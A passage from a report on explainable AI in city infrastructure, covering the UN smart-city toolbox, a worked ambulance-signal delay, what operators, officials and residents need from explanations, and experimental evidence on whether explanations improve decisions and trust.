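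Britain's Government Digital Service announced in *Working in the open* in March 2026 that officials had analysed how well the country's records increase public understanding and trust, but the announcement gives no results.

### The UN toolbox of November 2026

The newest remedy is a toolbox for city leaders that covers the whole life of a system. Two UN agencies, ITU and UN-Habitat, launched it on 4 November 2026 (U4SSC, *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities*). The first part has an eight-step process for running a project, safeguards that increase with risk, measurement tools and templates (U4SSC). Its four main rules are to start from the city's problem, keep public decisions under meaningful human control, apply stronger safeguards when the stakes are higher, and accept that not using AI can be the responsible choice (Gibson, 2026, *New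 UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities*).

Under the toolbox's account of human control, officials need enough understanding to question an output, enough time to consider it and the authority to depart from it. By this standard, an engineer who can see that a signal is behaving oddly but must ask the vendor to change it doesn't have meaningful control.

The toolbox also treats critical infrastructure as a high-impact use, and recommends human rights impact assessments, independent reviews and consultation with the people affected. This goes further than the EU AI Act, which exempts infrastructure from its assessment of fundamental rights. But the toolbox is guidance, so a city can ignore it, and a city that follows it doesn't have to publish any particular record. Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad are the first pilot cities, and U4SSC has invited others to test the toolbox in 2027.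 Evidence on whether it changes anything will have to come from those trials.

### An ambulance at a red light

Suppose an ambulance waits 39 seconds at a red light, and the patient's family asks the city why. A device in the ambulance requests a green light. A communications company's server forwards the request to a learned signal controller, whose vendor stores the controller's logs. After receiving a request, the signal needs 18 seconds to let pedestrians finish crossing and stop the traffic on the main road safely.

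| Time | Event | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| 08:14:06 | The ambulance requests a green light | Ambulance service |
| Unknown | The server forwards the request | Communications company |
| 08:14:20 | The ambulance stops at the red light | Ambulance service |
| 08:14:41 | The controller receives the request | Controller's vendor |
| 08:14:59 | The light turns green | City traffic department |

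The request took 35 seconds to arrive. Without that delay, the light would have changed at 08:14:24, and the ambulance would have waited 4 seconds.

A SHAP explanation of the controller's choice at 08:14:30 would miss this. The controller had no information about the ambulance yet, so the scores might attribute the red light almost entirely to a long queue on the main road. The scores would match what the model did, but the family would still get the wrong answer. A register entry saying that the signals give priority to ambulances would also be true, but no more helpful.

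No single organization can interpret the whole sequence. The ambulance service can read its vehicle's position, and a traffic engineer can confirm that the 18 seconds were necessary. The vendor may be the only one able to read what the controller received, and only the communications company can find out why its server was slow. Their clocks also have to be synchronized. If the ambulance's clock were 20 seconds fast, it would record the request at 08:14:26, and the delay would appear to be 15 seconds instead of 35.

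The ambulance service may hesitate to share its records because they concern a patient. The traffic department needs only the ambulance's position and the times of its messages, so the service can leave out the patient's name, address and condition.

The cause could also have been a software update. If the request had arrived on time but the controller had waited 35 seconds before acting on it, the engineer would ask the vendor to run the logged inputs through the current and previous software versions. If the previous version responded within a second, the update would be the likely cause.

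The traffic department should answer the family, because it runs the signals and can change them or return the junction to fixed timings. The ambulance service should answer to the department for its device, and the two companies should answer to the department for their parts of the system. If the department merely blames the vendor's AI, the family will have to seek an explanation from a company that may not owe them one.

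The department can do this properly only if it has a contractual right to the vendor's log and some way to get the communications company's log. Otherwise, it can tell the family when the ambulance requested a green light and when it got one, but not what happened in between. It also won't know whether the next ambulance will face the same delay. With complete records, an engineer could also check the last 200 requests. If 12 of them had arrived more than ten seconds late, the department would know it needed to repair the communication link and that retraining the controller wouldn't help.

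## What operators, officials and residents need from explanations

Operators, officials and residents may all want the same failure explained, but they have different decisions to make and different amounts of time. If an ambulance's request for a green light reaches the signal controller 35 seconds late, a traffic engineer who learns of the delay knows what to repair. The patient's family wants to know who is responsible and whether it could happen again, and the city council may ask how many other requests arrive late.

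| Recipient | Decision | Time available | Useful content | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Whether to act on an alert or override a signal | Seconds to minutes, sometimes hours on a power grid | What triggered the output, what is likely to happen next, when the system tends to fail | Time to read and check |
| Engineer | What to repair, adjust or retrain | Hours to weeks | Scores for each input, behaviour in many conditions, logs and version numbers | Doubt that the explanation matches the model |
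| Elected official | Whether to buy, keep or change a system | Weeks to months | Who gains and loses, error rates, what the designers chose to count | Too few staff who can interpret the evidence |
| Auditor or lawyer | Whether a system or decision is lawful | Weeks to years | The data and rules used, test results, a working copy | Access to the vendor's material |
| Vendor | What to fix and what to disclose | Days to months | Failures at the customer's sites, with the inputs | Commercial reasons not to share what it finds |
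| Resident | Whether to accept a decision, correct data or appeal | Minutes to read, often weeks to appeal | The reason, the personal data used, who is responsible, how to appeal | No right to an explanation of most infrastructure decisions |

The last column is a judgement that depends on the city. For instance, a city that writes its own software doesn't need a vendor's permission to show it to an auditor.

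People also move between these groups. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 experienced professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and all but two had held more than one role. They needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and some had to explain it to others. Only about half always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they already had. They needed access to people they trusted, such as an engineer or a vendor, to understand a system properly. A knowledgeable engineer on call may therefore be more useful to a control room than another chart.

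### One change at one junction

Suppose a city retrains the controller at one junction on traffic from August, when the school on the side street was closed. The side street's typical green light in the morning peak falls from 30 to 20 seconds. Each vehicle on the main road now waits 6 seconds less, each vehicle on the side street waits 25 seconds more, and each pedestrian crossing the main road waits 15 seconds more. The controller's reward counts only vehicles.

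| Effect per hour | August | September, with the school open |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on the main road | 1,200 × 6 = 7,200 s | 1,200 × 6 = 7,200 s |
| Lost on the side street | 150 × 25 = 3,750 s | 350 × 25 = 8,750 s |
| Lost by pedestrians | 20 × 15 = 300 s | 200 × 15 = 3,000 s |
| Result for vehicles | 3,450 s saved | 1,550 s lost |
| Result for everyone, with one person per vehicle | 3,150 s saved | 4,550 s lost |

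On the first morning of term, an operator sees a long queue on the side street. They need to know within seconds that Monday's update caused the queue, not a broken detector, and how long it can grow before it blocks the next junction. SHAP scores that attribute the red light mostly to the main road's queue wouldn't help the operator decide whether to override the signal.

An engineer can make more use of the scores. The engineer could run September's traffic through the old and new versions, find that the new one gives the side street's queue less weight, and trace this to the August data. The vendor needs the same inputs to check whether other customers have retrained on holiday traffic.

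A councillor doesn't need the scores, but does need to know that the new timing favoured drivers on the main road over people going to the school, and that nobody had set the controller to count pedestrians. An auditor would ask who approved the update and whether side streets lost out across the city. A parent stuck in the queue needs to know that the city changed the timing, why, and whom to contact.

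A single document could include all this, but the operator would not have time to find the relevant line and the parent might not understand most of the rest. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) illustrates the same problem with an imaginary intersection that explains itself to road users. A passenger in a self-driving car learns that roadworks make another route faster, while an ambulance driver asks for the quickest safe way through the intersection.

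### Whether explanations improve decisions

The largest summary of the evidence doesn't show that people using AI make better decisions when they are given explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

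The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' $g$:

$$g=J\,\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the average scores of the two groups, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $J$ is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

| Performance of people working with AI | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
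|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but often worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, participants were 55% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews and the AI was 73% accurate. Together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. When similar participants identified birds, they were 81% accurate and the AI was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

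Including an explanation from the AI made no significant difference to these results. Some explanations may still be useful, because the experiments covered very different tasks and their results varied widely, so helpful explanations could have been offset by harmful ones. But a city can't assume that adding explanations to an alert screen will improve decisions.

Human involvement tended to make results worse on tasks where AI outperformed people, and there are probably more of these tasks now because AI has improved greatly since 2023. Cities may still have reason to keep their operators, since the experiments measured average accuracy and an operator may be most valuable in a rare emergency that the system wasn't trained for. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving people and AI separate parts of a task according to their strengths. Only three of the experiments had tried this, and their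 small average gain could have been due to chance.

Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even wrong ones. People and AI together still did better than the AI alone.

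Operators can accept more of a system's alerts without judging them any better. Suppose a leak detector raises 100 alerts, of which 80 are real leaks and 20 are false alarms, and an operator decides which ones to act on.

| Explanation shown | Real leaks accepted | False alarms accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| One that makes every alert look convincing | 76 | 17 | 93 | 79 |
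| One that helps separate real leaks from false alarms | 76 | 5 | 81 | 91 |

A utility that measured only how often operators accepted alerts would choose the convincing explanation, even though that explanation leads to the fewest correct decisions. The third explanation barely changes the acceptance rate but prevents many mistakes. To tell them apart, the utility has to include known false alarms in its test.

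Operators' own opinions also affect whether they accept an AI's recommendations. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found in *‘Just like I thought’* that police officers followed AI recommendations that confirmed what they already thought. Officers who do this can reject some of the AI's mistakes, but they are unlikely to let it correct their own.

### Evidence from control rooms and cockpits

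Very few controlled studies seem to have tested explanations on the people who operate city traffic or energy systems. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in power-grid control rooms as still at an early stage. It discusses GridOptions, one of the first such tools used in a working control room, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. Its use shows that such tools can be used outside simulation, but not whether explanations help operators choose better plans.

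The evidence for traffic is even more limited. In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025), people with general knowledge of AI tried simple and detailed explanations of traffic-flow forecasts. One participant found the detailed SHAP explanation hard to understand even with extra descriptions, and another struggled with the table in the detailed LIME version. These comments can help a designer improve a screen, but they don't show whether a traffic operator would make better decisions using that screen.

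Aviation offers closer evidence, since pilots and air traffic controllers also make safety decisions under time pressure. Zhang (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, reports an experiment in which pilots used different versions of a decision-support tool. Pilots who received only recommendations relied on them too much. Compared with pilots using a baseline version, they thought significantly less about what lay beyond the system's limits and were no faster. Pilots with continuous support throughout the decision tended to be slightly faster than those with recommendations alone, but this support was less effective when a normal flight suddenly became abnormal.

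This suggests that a grid operator may benefit more from seeing a problem develop than from receiving a finished answer when a line is about to overload. However, control rooms differ from cockpits, and a grid operator often has longer to decide than a pilot. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* argues that researchers have often designed explanations from their own intuitions, with results no better than giving no explanation. It proposes first asking air traffic controllers whether they need explanations and what for.

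### Public trust and better judgement

Experiments with the public have mostly measured trust. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested reactions to two government decisions involving an algorithm, a denied visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The study compared accessibility (the algorithm is open to inspection) with explainability (people can learn the reasons for its decision). Explanations increased trust more than access to the algorithm did. They also partly increased trust in the official involved, but the effects differed between the visa and welfare cases.

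In *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China. Explanations again increased trust, but this time access to the algorithm mattered too. Transparency had more effect when officials had more discretion, as in the welfare case. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. Explanations have therefore increased trust in two countries, but the value of publishing the algorithm is less certain.

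Two Dutch experiments used a mock version of a real police system that gives people recommendations. In the first, described in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, 717 people saw an explanation of the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, both or neither. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested giving them specific instructions for getting the result they wanted. The researchers concluded that explanations of any form strengthen trust.

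Police can use this finding to encourage people to follow sound advice. But if almost any explanation increases trust, explanations can also increase trust in a faulty system. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticizes user studies for measuring what people believe about an AI system instead of whether an explanation helps them control it.

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment that measured confidence and judgement in 8,860 adults recruited online. Each participant saw five imaginary credit applications and decided whether to accept or challenge each result, earning money for correct answers. Some results were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its rules were flawed.

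The researchers randomly gave participants one of four explanations. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, another only the factors that mattered, and a third combined parts of both. The fourth added the exact rule that determined the applicant's creditworthiness. Participants who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but their judgments were worse on average.

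The list of data worked best overall. It helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but made them worse at spotting incorrect data. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information can hide an error among other details. It may also encourage people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule, without asking whether the rule was sound.

Both problems could affect people refused an electricity discount, such as the couple with the outdated income record or the widow given the wrong limit. The experiment used a simplified algorithm and imaginary applicants, so the results may not carry over exactly. A city can still test a refusal letter before sending it by giving different versions to volunteers and counting how many find a planted error.

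Trust still matters, even though it is a poor measure of judgement. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) argues that a building manager who doesn't trust an AI system will switch it off, even if it performed well in tests. It recommends technical explanations and manual overrides for managers, and simple dashboards and plain summaries for occupants. The argument is reasonable for a system that works well, but switching off a system that works badly is the right response, and a good explanation should make managers more likely to do so.

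### What residents and legal experts ask for

What residents want is less well documented than how they react to explanations. For *Understanding citizen perceptions of AI in the smart city*, Lehtiö, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022) collected 91 survey responses at a science event in Tampere, Finland, in January 2020, then interviewed seven residents. In the survey, 79 respondents expected AI to save time and 63 worried about privacy.

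The interviewees discussed imaginary services, including a smart bus stop, a chatbot for reporting icy pavements and an artwork that detected emotions. They disliked being monitored and didn't want AI to imitate people. They wanted useful results with little effort and would avoid AI that seemed too risky. Some felt no need to worry because they assumed experts or the city had made sure the technology was safe and legal.

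Lehtiö and colleagues asked interviewees about understandability, but none of the five main themes they found was a wish to know how a model reached its output. People wanted control over their data, and those who reported a problem wanted to hear that the city had received the report and what was happening with it. The sample was small, and visitors to a science event may be more enthusiastic about technology than other residents. The services were also mostly optional, and someone who has just missed an appointment because of a traffic signal or lost a benefit might ask for a much fuller explanation.

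In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts on the GDPR to judge explanations of a refused loan. They received nine completed questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. The explanations included SHAP scores, counterfactuals and short rules, all computed for a random forest that predicted credit risk.

Most of the experts found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. SHAP scores averaged over all customers were especially unhelpful because they showed nothing about the person who was refused. Scores for the individual decision were better, but several experts would have preferred plain text to a chart. A small majority thought counterfactuals would help someone contest the decision, but not check whether it was lawful or fair. One expert said a counterfactual could make a customer happy by showing how to qualify next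 time, but would not help anyone assess discrimination.

This partly supports the EU court's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case that this kind of explanation might be enough. However, only six experts judged the counterfactuals. State and colleagues chose their participants for their expertise and don't claim that their opinions are representative.

For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts about the EU AI Act, seven of them from the private sector. The experts wanted explanations suited to each audience, and one called tools like SHAP too technical for most users. Several feared that vague requirements would lead companies to produce superficial explanations just to comply. They favoured rules for specific sectors and supervised trials in which companies could test ways of complying.

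Similar problems appeared outside law. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Nalepa, 2024) reports interviews with 39 people whose knowledge of data science, charts and the model's subject varied. The interviews revealed limitations in common explanation methods and a need to design explanations around each group's questions. None of these studies asked residents about a real decision by a traffic, water or energy system.

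### Where the needs conflict

Operators need short explanations, while engineers and auditors need detailed ones. An operator who handles 60 alerts an hour has a minute for each, so a 20-second explanation takes a third of that time. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed responses and reduced satisfaction. A screen can show the triggering sensor first and keep the rest behind a button, but somebody must decide on that order. If the first view leaves out a warning that the sensor is often wrong, the operator may never look for it.

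Openness and security conflict when a resident's complaint depends on information that could help an attacker. Suppose a grid operator disconnects the same district twice in a month, and residents suspect the software uses the wrong capacity for a power line. An independent reviewer with confidential access could check the figure, but the residents would still have to trust the reviewer's answer.

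Explaining a single decision can also distract from the reasons for a policy. A driver might learn that a detector missed their car, which would justify a repair. If the detector worked and the controller gives priority to the main road, the driver needs to know who chose that priority and why. An explanation that covers only the detector or only the policy could leave the other problem unaddressed.

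### A justification and a way to appeal

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, distinguish explaining how a system works from explaining the norms and reasons behind its decisions and use. They interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design, who discussed software that France's family-benefits agency used to detect possible welfare fraud. The software covered 13 million households, and the agency selected about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation.

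The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is much easier to read than a neural network, but this didn't remove the main objections. Civil-society groups said the system discriminated against marginalized people and was ineffective. One expert thought that a hypothetical claimant flagged by the model had no real chance of contesting it, because the chosen indicators counted against people like her and she could hardly change them. She could learn from a list of scores which circumstances had made her look suspicious, but not why the agency was entitled to hold them against her.

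Edwards and Veale argued that most people want the problem fixed, which is a strong reason to give residents a justification and a way to appeal before offering them a model explanation. If they are right, residents need to reach somebody with the authority to fix it. That doesn't always require a court, since an ombudsperson or a city official can settle many complaints.

The opposing view is that people can't challenge what they don't understand, or, as one of Schmude and colleagues' experts said, "contesting presupposes understanding". A justification can also be sincere but false. A city might say its signals give priority to buses when the controller's reward counts every vehicle equally. Residents would then argue about a policy the signals don't follow, and an appeals officer who couldn't question the software might just repeat its result.

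Evidence is mixed on whether explanations lead to challenges. Schmude and colleagues cite one study in which counterfactuals revealed inconsistencies and led people to challenge the system behind a decision. In another, explanations made people feel better informed but didn't prompt them to question the process as a whole.

Residents should receive a justification for the decision, any personal data used to make it, and a way to appeal. An engineer or independent auditor should use model explanations and tests to check that the justification is true. Residents should also be able to ask for the technical details, because officials may overlook a fault that someone affected would notice.

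Some of the experts feared that a good appeals system would attract too many complaints, or that people would use it only to delay decisions they disliked. Group complaints can reduce the work and reveal patterns that wouldn't show up in an individual appeal. If 40 parents complain about the signal near the school, the city can restore the old timings and review the change once for all of them. An engineer can then retrain the controller on term-time traffic. But if the council chose to favour the main road, the parents' disagreement is with the council, and a more accurate explanation of the controller won't settle it.
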